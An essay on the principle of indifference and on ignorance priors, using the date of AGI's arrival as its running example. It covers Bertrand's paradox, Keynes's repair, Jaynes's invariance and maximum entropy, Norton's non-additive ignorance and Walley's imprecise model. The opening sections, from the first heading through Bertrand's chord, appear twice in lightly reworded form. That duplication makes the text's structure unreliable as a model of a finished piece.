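# The principle of indifference and ignorance priors about when transformative AI will arrive

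## What is the principle of indifference, and why does its answer depend on how the possibilities are divided?

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to a set of cases when we have no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. For example, each face of a six-sided die with no known bias gets a probability of 1/6. The idea is as old as the mathematical theory of probability, and the main objection to it is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided into cases.

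Probability here means the confidence that a reasonable person places in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the probability that someone holds before taking some piece of evidence into account, and an ignorance prior is meant to express having no relevant information at all. To get an ignorance prior from the principle of indifference, we divide the possibilities into cases that exclude one another and together cover everything. This division is called a partition. If it has n cases, each gets a probability of 1/n.

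Suppose someone assumes that AGI will arrive in the next hundred years and knows nothing else about the date. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) The principle of indifference gives the first decade a probability of 1/2 if the cases are "in the first decade" and "in the other nine decades", but 1/10 if the cases are the ten separate decades. This is called partition dependence, because the probability of the same event changes with how the possibilities are divided, even though the person knows no more or less about it.

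The ten-way division seems fairer only because its cases cover equal numbers of years, and someone wholly ignorant of the date does not know that years are the right measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Terrence Fine's general argument from 1973 that if we are truly ignorant about some alternatives, we are just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities for each.

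### From Bernoulli to Keynes

Jacob Bernoulli gave the reasoning in *Ars conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713. He wrote that any ball in an urn with known numbers of white and black balls is as likely to be drawn as any other, because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short historical note collecting the original passages, observes that Bernoulli made the point only about this urn. Leibniz had made a more general claim in a memorandum of 1678, which van Fraassen cites in *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry arguments in probability. Leibniz equated probability with degrees of possibility and held that metaphysics could prove the rule.

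Bernoulli's nephew Daniel soon applied the rule to the orbits of the planets. In an essay that shared a prize of the Paris Academy of Sciences, he noted that all six known planets orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. He treated every angle as equally likely and the planets as independent, which gave a probability of (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million, and concluded that chance could not explain the arrangement. If he had instead treated every direction of an orbit's axis as equally likely, each planet would have contributed about 1/117 rather than 1/12, giving a much smaller probability but the same conclusion.

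In his *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités* (1814), Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally uncertain about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that possibility does not come in degrees, and that if "equally possible" just means "equally probable", the definition is circular. The principle of indifference seems to avoid this circularity when we have no evidence, because it bases the equality on a lack of reasons to favour any case. But we nearly always have some evidence, and usually it is balanced. The obvious way to explain "balanced" is that the evidence makes the cases equally probable, which brings back the circularity.

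Sources disagree about who gave the rule its older name. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, credits Bernoulli with formulating it as the "Principle of Insufficient Reason". Bernoulli's Latin contains the reasoning but no name for it, and the original passages suggest that the name came from Johannes von Kries's 1886 German treatise on probability. Von Kries stated the rule in general terms, said in the next paragraph that he would call it the *Princip des mangelnden Grundes* (principle of insufficient reason), and later referred to it as the principle "von uns so genannten" (so named by us).

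The modern name comes from Keynes, who called the old one "clumsy and unsatisfactory" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Right after stating the principle, he warned that it leads to contradictions. At first he was willing to keep it only as a negative test, under which two propositions cannot be equally probable while we have any ground for discriminating between them. He also noticed that deciding we have "no reason" to favor one possibility requires judging which known differences are relevant. We know that the black balls in an urn differ from the white ones, but we treat the difference as irrelevant. It would matter a great deal if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we were fishing with a magnet.

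### The book, the cubes and the chord

Keynes's first example is a book of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, and with no reason to favour either, "red" has probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, so do "black" and "blue". These three colours exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2. A defender of the principle might reply that we do know something relevant, since we know that one book cannot be two colours at once. Keynes answered that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book, and that a principle we could use only when we knew nothing about either would have no practical use.

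His second version is closer to the case of the decades. Someone who knows nothing about the size of countries has no reason to think a stranger more or less likely to live in France than in Great Britain, or in France than in Ireland. Treating each pair as equally likely makes the stranger twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. Yet this person also has no reason to think the British Isles more likely than France. Keynes remarks that the number of names we know for parts of a region is hardly evidence about its population.

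The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because it arises even when nobody lumps cases together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of an example from van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. If we spread belief evenly over length, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But the cubes with sides of at most half a foot are exactly the cubes with faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, out of a possible 1, so an even spread over face area gives 1/4. They are also exactly the cubes with a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

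The probabilities differ because squaring stretches the upper end of the scale. Sides from 0 to 1/2 cover a quarter of the range of areas, and sides from 1/2 to 1 cover the rest. An even spread of probability over area therefore favors longer sides, with density 2L at length L, and an even spread over volume favors them more, with density 3L². An even spread over the nth power of the side gives a probability of (1/2)ⁿ that the side is at most 1/2. Since n can be any positive number, this probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

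A similar problem arises when we switch from a quantity to its reciprocal. In an example that Keynes borrowed from von Kries, we know only that the volume of a unit mass of some substance is between 1 and 3, so its density is between 1/3 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over volume, the range from 1 to 1.5 gets a probability of 1/4. If we spread it evenly over density, the same range, now 2/3 to 1, gets 1/2 because it covers half of the possible densities.

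The best-known paradox of this kind is due to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in the late 1880s. Draw a chord (a straight line joining two points of a circle) at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Bertrand actually asked for the chance that it is shorter, but most later writers have turned the question round. If the circle has radius r, each side of the triangle has length r√3 and passes at a distance of r/2 from the centre. There are three ways to go on:

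- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every position of the other end as equally likely. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- Fix the direction of the chord and treat every distance from the centre, from 0 to r, as equally likely. The chord is longer if that distance is less than r/2. The probability is 1/2.
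- Treat every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of radius r/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is false, none is exact, and the question is badly posed (quoted in Norton, *Problems for Probability*). He took this as a reason to exclude infinite sets of cases from such calculations.

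A defender of the principle may say that Bertrand's question is badly posed because it combines several questions, each of which can be answered by applying indifference. Van Fraassen replies that this defence gives up the principle, which was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. If someone must first tell us which quantity to spread probability evenly over, we no longer need the principle. I don't see a good answer to this objection as long as the choice of quantity has to come from outside the problem. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive the choice from the problem itself, arguing that the symmetries of the chord problem single out one solution.

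## What is the principle of indifference, and why does its answer depend on how the possibilities are divided?

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each case when we have no reason to think any case more likely than another. For a six-sided die with no known bias, it gives each face a probability of 1/6. The idea is as old as the mathematical theory of probability, and the main objection to it is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide the possibilities into cases.

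Probability here means the degree of confidence a reasonable person has in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the probability someone holds before considering some piece of evidence, and an ignorance prior is one meant to express having no relevant information at all. The principle of indifference derives an ignorance prior from a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into cases that exclude one another and together cover everything. If the partition has n cases, the principle assigns each a probability of 1/n.

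Suppose a person assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within the next hundred years and knows nothing else about the date. AGI here means computer programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the person divides the possibilities into "the first decade" and "the other nine decades" and gives each an equal probability, the first decade gets 1/2. If the person divides them into ten separate decades, the first decade gets 1/10. This is called partition dependence, because equal shares give the same event different probabilities under different partitions, even though the person's ignorance is the same.

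The ten-way division looks fairer because its cases are equally long in years, but someone wholly ignorant of the date does not know that years are the right measure. Terrence Fine made the general point in 1973, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes: if we are truly ignorant about some alternatives, we are just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities depending on which of these we apply it to.

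### From Bernoulli to Keynes

Jacob Bernoulli gave the reasoning in *Ars conjectandi*, published in 1713, after his death. He wrote that each ball in an urn with known numbers of white and black balls is equally likely to come out, because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short historical note that collects the original passages, notes that Bernoulli made the point only about this urn. Leibniz had already taken a more general view in a 1678 memorandum, which van Fraassen cites in *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry arguments in probability. Leibniz equated probability with degrees of possibility and held that metaphysics could prove the rule.

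Bernoulli's nephew Daniel applied the rule to the planets in an essay that shared a prize of the Paris Academy of Sciences. He noted that all six planets then known orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Treating every angle as equally likely and the planets as independent, he put the probability of this alignment at (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million, and concluded that chance could not explain it. If he had instead treated every direction of an orbit's axis as equally likely, each planet would have contributed about 1/117 rather than 1/12. The probability would have been much smaller, though his conclusion would have been the same.

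Laplace's *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités* (1814) defines the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally uncertain about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that possibility does not come in degrees, and that the definition is circular if "equally possible" just means "equally probable". The principle of indifference may not avoid this circularity. It bases the equality on a lack of reasons to favour any case, but we rarely lack evidence altogether. Usually our evidence is balanced, and the obvious way to explain "balanced" is that the evidence makes the cases equally probable.

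Sources disagree about who gave the rule its older name. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, credits Bernoulli with formulating it as the "Principle of Insufficient Reason". Bernoulli's Latin text contains the reasoning but doesn't name it, and the original passages suggest that the name came from Johannes von Kries's 1886 German treatise on probability. Von Kries stated the rule in general terms, said he would call it the *Princip des mangelnden Grundes* (principle of insufficient reason), and later referred to it as the principle "von uns so genannten" (so named by us).

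The modern name comes from Keynes, who found the old one "clumsy and unsatisfactory". In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he warned that the rule as it stood leads to contradictions, though he thought it sound as a negative test: two propositions cannot be equally probable while we have any ground for discriminating between them. He also noticed that saying we have "no reason" to favour one possibility requires a judgment about which known differences are relevant. We know that the black balls in an urn differ from the white ones, but we treat the difference as irrelevant. It would matter a great deal if the black balls were iron, the white ones tin, and we were drawing them with a magnet.

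### The book, the cubes and the chord

Keynes's first example is a book of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, and with no reason to favour either, "red" gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" each get 1/2. These colours exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2. A defender might say that we know something relevant, because we know that a book cannot be two colours at once. Keynes answered that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. A principle that we could use only when we knew nothing about the colours or the book would have no practical value.

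Another of Keynes's examples is closer to the case of the decades. Someone who knows nothing about the size of countries has no reason to think a stranger more likely to live in France than in Great Britain, or the reverse, and the same is true of France and Ireland. If each pair is treated as equally likely, the stranger is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. Yet this person also has no reason to favor either the British Isles or France. Keynes remarks that the number of names we happen to know for parts of a region is hardly evidence about its population.

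The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because it arises even when nobody lumps cases together. Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version simplifies the arithmetic by using sides between 0 and 1 foot. If we spread belief evenly over length, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most half a foot exactly when its faces are at most 1/4 of a square foot, out of a possible 1, so spreading belief evenly over face area gives 1/4. The same cubes are exactly those with a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so spreading belief evenly over volume gives 1/8.

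The answers differ because squaring stretches the upper end of the scale. Sides from 0 to 1/2 account for a quarter of the range of areas, and sides from 1/2 to 1 account for the other three quarters. An even spread over area therefore favors longer sides, with density 2L at length L, and an even spread over volume favors them more, with density 3L². In general, an even spread over the nth power of the side gives a probability of (1/2)ⁿ that the side is at most 1/2. Since n can be any positive number, we can get any probability between 0 and 1.

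Taking reciprocals causes a similar problem. In an example Keynes borrowed from von Kries, we know only that the volume of a unit mass of some substance lies between 1 and 3, so its density lies between 1/3 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over volume, the range from 1 to 1.5 gets a probability of 1/4. That range corresponds to densities from 2/3 to 1, which is half of the possible range, so spreading probability evenly over density gives it 1/2.

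The best-known paradox of this kind is due to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in the late 1880s. Draw a chord (a straight line joining two points of a circle) at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Bertrand actually asked for the chance that it is shorter, but later writers have mostly turned the question round. If the circle has radius r, each side of the triangle has length r√3 and passes at a distance of r/2 from the centre. Indifference can then enter in different places:

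- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every position of the other end as equally likely. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- Fix the direction of the chord and treat every distance from the centre, from 0 to r, as equally likely. The chord is longer if that distance is less than r/2. The probability is 1/2.
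- Treat every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of radius r/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

In a French passage reproduced in Norton's *Problems for Probability*, Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is false, none is exact, and the question is badly posed. He took such results as a reason to exclude infinite sets of cases from the calculation.

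A defender of the principle may say that Bertrand's question is merely ambiguous, combining several questions, and that indifference answers each of them. Van Fraassen replies that this defence abandons the principle. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, and if somebody must first tell us which quantity to spread probability evenly over, we no longer need it. That seems right if the choice of quantity has to come from outside the problem. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive the choice from the problem itself, arguing that the symmetries of the chord problem single out one solution.

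### Keynes's condition

Keynes thought he could repair the principle by applying it only to indivisible cases. He noticed that the contradictions arise when one of the supposedly equal cases is made up of smaller cases of the same kind. If the cases are written in a common form φ(x), such as "the colour of the book is x", then a case φ(a) is divisible if, on our evidence, it is equivalent to "φ(b) or φ(c)", where φ(b) and φ(c) are both possible but can't both be true.

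This resolves the contradiction about the book. "Not red" breaks up into "black", "blue" and so on, so the principle does not apply to "red" and "not red". If we knew that the publisher binds only in red, black or blue, each of these three indivisible cases would have probability 1/3, and the total would be 1. This also resolves the contradiction about the British Isles, provided that we define "country" so that no country contains two others. And it rules out the two-way division of the century, because "the other nine decades" breaks up into decades.

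The repair has a drawback even where we can count the cases. Suppose two cards from different packs lie face down, and we turn one over and find it black. If the equal cases are "both black", "one of each" and "both red", the chance that the other card is black is 2/3. If we list the colour of each card separately, there are four equal cases and the chance is 1/2. Keynes endorsed the longer list, since "one of each" can come about in two ways. But if we count that way, then however many balls we draw from an urn of unknown composition, we learn nothing about the colour of the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next trial from past ones, requires the first way of counting.

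The condition as worded also misses some conflicts. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, on which someone has picked a square by an unknown method. If the five rows get equal shares, the top square gets 1/5 and so does the bottom one. Both are in the middle column, which therefore gets at least 2/5. If the five columns get equal shares, the middle column gets only 1/5. No row is made up of other rows, and the same is true of columns, so the condition allows both divisions. Keynes would have to rely on his broader requirement that the relevant evidence be the same for all the cases, and point out that the rows contain different numbers of squares. That is a reasonable reply, but it again depends on a judgment about relevance, in this case that the number of squares matters.

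Continuous quantities such as length and time have no indivisible cases, because every interval contains shorter ones. Norton shows that this problem affects even the book example, because real colours shade into one another. If equal intervals of wavelength get equal probability, light of 400 to 500 nanometres is as probable as light of 600 to 700. But the first band covers more than twice as wide a range of frequencies, so if equal intervals of frequency get equal probability, it is more than twice as probable as the second.

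Keynes had a method for some of these cases. To assign probabilities to a point's position on a line, he divided the line into m equal lengths, gave each a probability of 1/m, and let the lengths shrink. This works once we know that length is the quantity to divide equally. He conceded that the method can't be used for volume and density, because they have no definite units for judging whether two ranges are equal. For the chord, he said that we must treat it as the limit of a very thin area and know which kind of area, such as a narrow triangle when one end is fixed or a strip with parallel sides when the direction is fixed. This removes the contradiction, but anyone who doesn't know which area to use gets no answer. Keynes could accept that because he held that a probability need not have a numerical value. His method is less useful to someone who wants a number for the first decade, because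 dividing the century into equal decades gives 1/10 only after someone has chosen calendar time as the quantity to divide equally.

### How people respond to a partition

Psychologists have found that people tend to adopt whichever partition a question suggests. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people about the same event in two wordings. Asking for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" suggests two cases, Sunday being the hottest or not, and an ignorance prior of 1/2. Asking for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" suggests seven cases, one for each day, and an ignorance prior of 1/7.

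In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) collected the results of four of the original studies before repeating those studies. In the table, n is the number of cases that the many-case wording suggests, and the number of participants is in brackets.

| Task | Two-case wording | Many-case wording |
|---|---|---|
| Judging events about which people knew next to nothing | 19% answered exactly 1/n (41) | 49% answered exactly 1/n (53) |
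| Judging a group of cases whose equal share exceeds 1/2 | mean answer 0.61 (22) | mean answer 0.72 (20) |
| Judging a job candidate's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter | median answer 0.40 (32) | median answer 0.23 (41) |
| Choosing between a fixed option and a riskier one, with real rewards for some | 23% took the risk (74) | 11% took the risk (70) |

In the task with a group of cases, equal shares implied a higher number, and the answers went up. This rules out the explanation that the many-case wording simply makes people give lower numbers. In the job candidate task, the wording still changed participants' answers even though they had some real evidence.

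The groups in the original study were small. Ding and Feldman repeated it with 603 American participants recruited online and found the effect again, though weaker, for the group of cases, the job candidate and two of the three questions on unfamiliar events. They found no consistent support for it on the third question or in the choice between options. So the effect on stated probabilities looks real but modest, and the effect on decisions is doubtful.

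This dependence also appears in professional decision analysis, where analysts commonly give an expert a list of exclusive events and ask for a probability for each. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the answers lean towards equal shares for the events on whatever list the analyst drew up. They attribute this to people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) models such a judgment as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. As an invented example, suppose that a forecaster's evidence supports 5% for AGI in the first decade of a century, and that evidence and equal shares carry equal weight. The forecaster would give that decade 27.5% if the options were that decade and the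 rest of the century, but 7.5% if the options were all ten decades.

An imprecise probability represents a belief by a set or interval of probabilities instead of one number, so a person who knows nothing could answer "anywhere from 0 to 1" under every partition. But in the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and these still depended on the partition.

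## Can a rule pick the right division, or is ignorance not a probability at all?

Untrained people tend to follow whichever partition a question suggests, but a rule might still tell them which one to use. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that Bertrand's chord question has a single answer because it leaves out the circle's size and position. Someone who knows only what the question states knows the same amount whether the circle grows, shrinks or moves, so if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same too. The argument assumes that we should assign the same probabilities whenever we have the same state of knowledge.

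### Invariance

Jaynes pictured the chords as long straws tossed onto a circle on the floor. Let G(a) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within aR of the centre, where R is the circle's radius. The midpoint lies that close exactly when the straw also crosses a smaller circle of radius aR with the same centre. For the straws that do, the problem is the same on a smaller scale, so the probability that the midpoint lies within abR must be G(b). Hence G(ab) = G(a) × G(b), which means that G(a) = a^q for some positive q.

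The chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, so the probability is (1/2)^q. An even spread over the chord's end points, which gave 1/3, is no longer possible because it makes G(a) equal to (2/π) arcsin a, which is not a power of a. An even spread over the distance from the centre (q = 1) and an even spread over the area of the circle (q = 2) both remain possible.

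We can decide between them by moving the circle slightly, which changes the distance from its centre to each straw by an amount that depends on the straw's direction. Only an even spread over distances stays the same under these shifts, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes had expected this, because any other distribution would give different results on different circles, and someone who can't reliably hit a particular circle doesn't have enough control to produce those differences.

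The same reasoning applies to a positive quantity of unknown scale, such as a waiting time t. Suppose one person measures it in minutes and another in seconds. Jaynes argued that if both are equally ignorant, they should use the same density function p. They must also give the same event the same probability. If the second person's number is k times the first's, these conditions require k·p(kt) = p(t) for every positive k. The only solutions are p(t) = K/t, where K is a constant.

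Under this density, the probability that t lies between a and b is K ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. A wait of 1 to 10 years is therefore as probable as one of 10 to 100 years. But there are infinitely many of these tenfold intervals between zero and infinity, all equally probable, so no choice of K makes the total probability 1. It is infinite if K is positive and zero if K is zero.

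To get probabilities, we have to add end-points. This gives a log-uniform prior, which assigns the same probability to every order of magnitude (factor of ten) within a range. Some forecasters apply this prior to the computing power that AGI will need. The choice of end-points has a large effect. If the wait is between 1 and 100 years, the probability that it is under ten years is 1/2. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 years lowers this to 1/3, while keeping it at 100 years and lowering the bottom limit to a month raises the probability to about 0.68. Choosing end-points also means choosing a scale, which we were supposed not to know.

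Jaynes's derivation has a gap. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, points out that the two observers are not in exactly the same state of knowledge, since both know that the reading in minutes will be 1/60 of the reading in seconds. Jaynes has to make the additional, though plausible, assumption that this difference is too slight to matter.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommended the principle of maximum entropy for the common case where we know something about a quantity but not enough to fix its distribution. Among all the distributions that fit what we know, we choose the one with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one case has all the probability and greatest when every case has the same share.

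Suppose we know that a die's long-run average is 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. One distribution with that average gives 1/2 to four and 1/2 to five. Its entropy is only 0.69, and it rules out the other faces for no reason. Jaynes's general solution makes pᵢ proportional to exp(λi) here, so each face is more probable than the one before by a constant factor. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449:

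| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 1.61. A fair die has an entropy of 1.79, the highest possible for six cases, so if we knew nothing about the average, maximizing entropy would give each face a probability of 1/6. Without any constraint, maximum entropy is the same as the principle of indifference, and it depends on the partition in the same way.

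A continuous quantity has no list of cases to start from. If we cut its range into n equal intervals, the greatest possible entropy is ln n, which grows without limit as the intervals shrink. The usual solution is to maximise −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx instead, where m is a reference measure, a density that fixes in advance how much weight each range gets. If we know nothing else, the maximising p is m. In the cube factory, we would still have to choose whether m is even over length, area or volume.

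Jaynes acknowledged that the results of maximum entropy change with the choice of parameter and that the method needs a further principle, which he proposed to supply through invariance. So for continuous quantities, maximum entropy determines the partition only if the invariance argument works.

### Do the symmetries come from the problem?

Shackel replies that Jaynes solved a different problem from Bertrand's. When straws fall on a floor, the same line can cut many circles, and Jaynes used this to link the probabilities for one circle to those for another. Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle without supposing that the same line also makes a chord in any other circle, so his question doesn't provide that link.

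Bertrand's paradox returns if we apply indifference to the methods of choosing a chord. Averaging his three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.361, but if we find a second method that gives 1/3 and count it separately, the average falls to about 0.354. Shackel makes the general point that there is no natural way to spread probability evenly over all the possible probability measures on chords.

Drory's objection is more damaging because it applies even if we accept all of Jaynes's symmetries. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that these symmetries lead to each of Bertrand's answers, depending on how we select the chord. For example, we could throw a dart with a straw attached, then turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we move the circle, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's straws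 the line stays and the midpoint changes. For the probabilities to be unaffected by the move, the midpoint must now be equally likely to fall in equal areas of the circle, so the answer is 1/4.

Drory gets 1/3 by spinning a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circumference, then spinning it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The angles don't depend on the circle's size, and nobody has said which way the experimenter faces before each spin, so both angles must be evenly distributed. Drory also tested a variant by balancing a stick on the circumference and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than the triangle's side. An experiment that produces 1/2 therefore cannot show that 1/2 is the right answer to Bertrand's question, because this one supports 1/3.

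Bertrand's question doesn't say where the circle is, so a defender of Jaynes could say that tossing straws is special because the tosser can ignore the circle altogether. An experimenter using the spinner has to find the centre first, but the procedure is then the same wherever the centre is. "The position does not matter" could mean that the same lines must serve every circle, or only that the same procedure must work on every circle, and Bertrand's question doesn't settle which. Drory concludes that invariance is useful for calculating the distribution once we know the procedure, but that we cannot use it to choose the procedure.

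Others defend the principle of indifference without defending Jaynes's answer. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling random events need not preserve their probabilities, and argue that this does not undermine the principle. But they also argue that no way of specifying the principle's content can guarantee accurate predictions, so their defence offers little to a forecaster who hoped to get a trustworthy number from ignorance.

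*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson 2024) states the principle exactly within a system of inductive logic, which extends ordinary formal logic to statements about probability. If we can swap symbols in our description of a problem without changing anything we know, then any two statements that the swap exchanges must have equal probability. For example, we can swap the names of a coin's two sides, so heads gets 1/2. But no swap exchanges "red" and "not red" in Keynes's book example, so the rule does not give 1/2 and the contradiction never arises.

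The drawback of this consistency is that the rule often gives no answer. For the chord, it requires only that rotating the circle not change the probabilities, and Swanson proves that every answer from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. The rule also doesn't restrict the probabilities for a number if we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of a date if we know only that it falls within the next hundred years, so the rule doesn't give a probability for the first decade.

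Adding vocabulary can change this. If we add a name for 1 − c, the distribution of c must be symmetric about 1/2. If we instead add a name for a certain other function of c, the probability that c is at most 1/3 must be 1/2. According to Swanson, a new name changes the problem because we can no longer tell from our description which number was the original. That makes the system consistent, but the result now depends on the choice of vocabulary, much as it depended on the choice of partition.

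### Ignorance without additive probabilities

Norton thinks that the principle of indifference is sound and that the mistake is to assume that ignorance is a probability distribution. Suppose we are completely ignorant about which of three cases, A, B and C, is true, so that each gets the same degree of belief, I. If we merge B and C into the single case "B or C", we are just as ignorant about whether A or "B or C" is true, so "B or C" must also get I. If these degrees were probabilities, the probability of "B or C" would be the sum of the probabilities of B and C. That would require I = 2I, which holds only if I = 0, and then the probabilities of the three cases could not add up to 1.

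A defender of the principle might object to the merging, as Keynes did. Norton therefore uses an example without merging. A glass holds wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. An even spread over the first ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is more wine than water, while an even spread over the second gives 2/3. We can have no reason to prefer either ratio, because swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other.

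Invariance can deal with this case. The density K/x, with K = 1/ln 4, treats the two ratios alike and gives 1/2, although other densities do so too. But greater ignorance means more symmetries to respect, and they conflict. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x by either 1 − x or 1 − √(2x − x²) gives a description of exactly the same form. Both replacements reverse the order of the values. The first requires "x is below 0.5" to be as probable as "x is above 0.5", while the second requires it to be as probable as "x is above 0.134". The probability that x lies between 0.134 and 0.5 must therefore be zero. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the probability from the whole range. Jaynes saw the difficulty in 1973, writing of the wine and water that "the invariance group is too large, and no solution can conform to it".

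Norton's alternative gives the same degree of belief to every claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true should believe it as much as its negation. If these degrees were probabilities, they would bring back the contradiction about the book's colour, but Norton avoids it by giving up additivity.

His account describes total ignorance well, but it is hard to use. He concedes that we cannot add these degrees of belief or revise them by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. They also do not distinguish "AGI will arrive in the first decade" from "AGI will arrive in one of the first nine decades", although even an ignorant person should prefer to bet on the second. But Norton's criticism of ignorance priors does not depend on this account. If we can give equal probabilities only once we know which partition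 is right, then any prior that yields a number is at best what he calls a "partial ignorance prior".

### Imprecise probability and Walley's model

Imprecise probability keeps additivity because it represents a belief as a set of ordinary probability distributions. Total ignorance is the set of all such distributions, which gives every uncertain claim the interval from 0 to 1. The nine decades are still a better bet than the first alone, because no distribution in the set makes them less probable than the first. Norton objects that exchanging every claim with its negation turns an additive measure into one that is not additive, so the set lacks a symmetry that ignorance should have. But the intervals do have this symmetry, because a claim and its negation both get 0 to 1, so the objection has little force against someone who uses only the intervals.

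The statistician Peter Walley showed in 1996 how such a set can learn from repeated trials. Each prior in his set acts like a record of c imaginary trials, a fraction t of which were successes. After s successes in n real trials, that prior gives the next success a probability of (s + ct)/(n + c). Walley fixes c, which measures caution, and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The probability of success on the next trial therefore lies between s/(n + c) and (s + c)/(n + c). Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is the special case with c = 2 and t = 1/2. With c = 2, the intervals are:

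| Trials | Successes | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The model also removes one kind of partition dependence. Suppose 3 of 10 marbles drawn from a bag were red. The usual extension of Laplace's rule to k colours gives the next marble a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + k) of being red, which is 1/3 if we list only "red" and "not red" but 1/5 if we list ten colours. Walley's interval is 0.25 to 0.42 either way, though someone still has to decide what counts as a trial.

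No amount of evidence can narrow the probability interval from a completely vacuous set of priors, which is the obvious objection to starting from complete ignorance. If we put no upper limit on c, the set includes priors that any given amount of evidence barely changes. Even after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower bound 1,000/(1,000 + c) can be as close to zero as we like, so the interval is still 0 to 1. Walley avoids this by limiting c. His model is then vacuous about the first trial but not about how quickly to learn from the results, and we can't derive the right speed from ignorance. After ten failures, the upper bound is 1/11 if c = 1 and 1/6 if c = 2. For an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, more failures lower the upper bound but leave the lower bound at zero.

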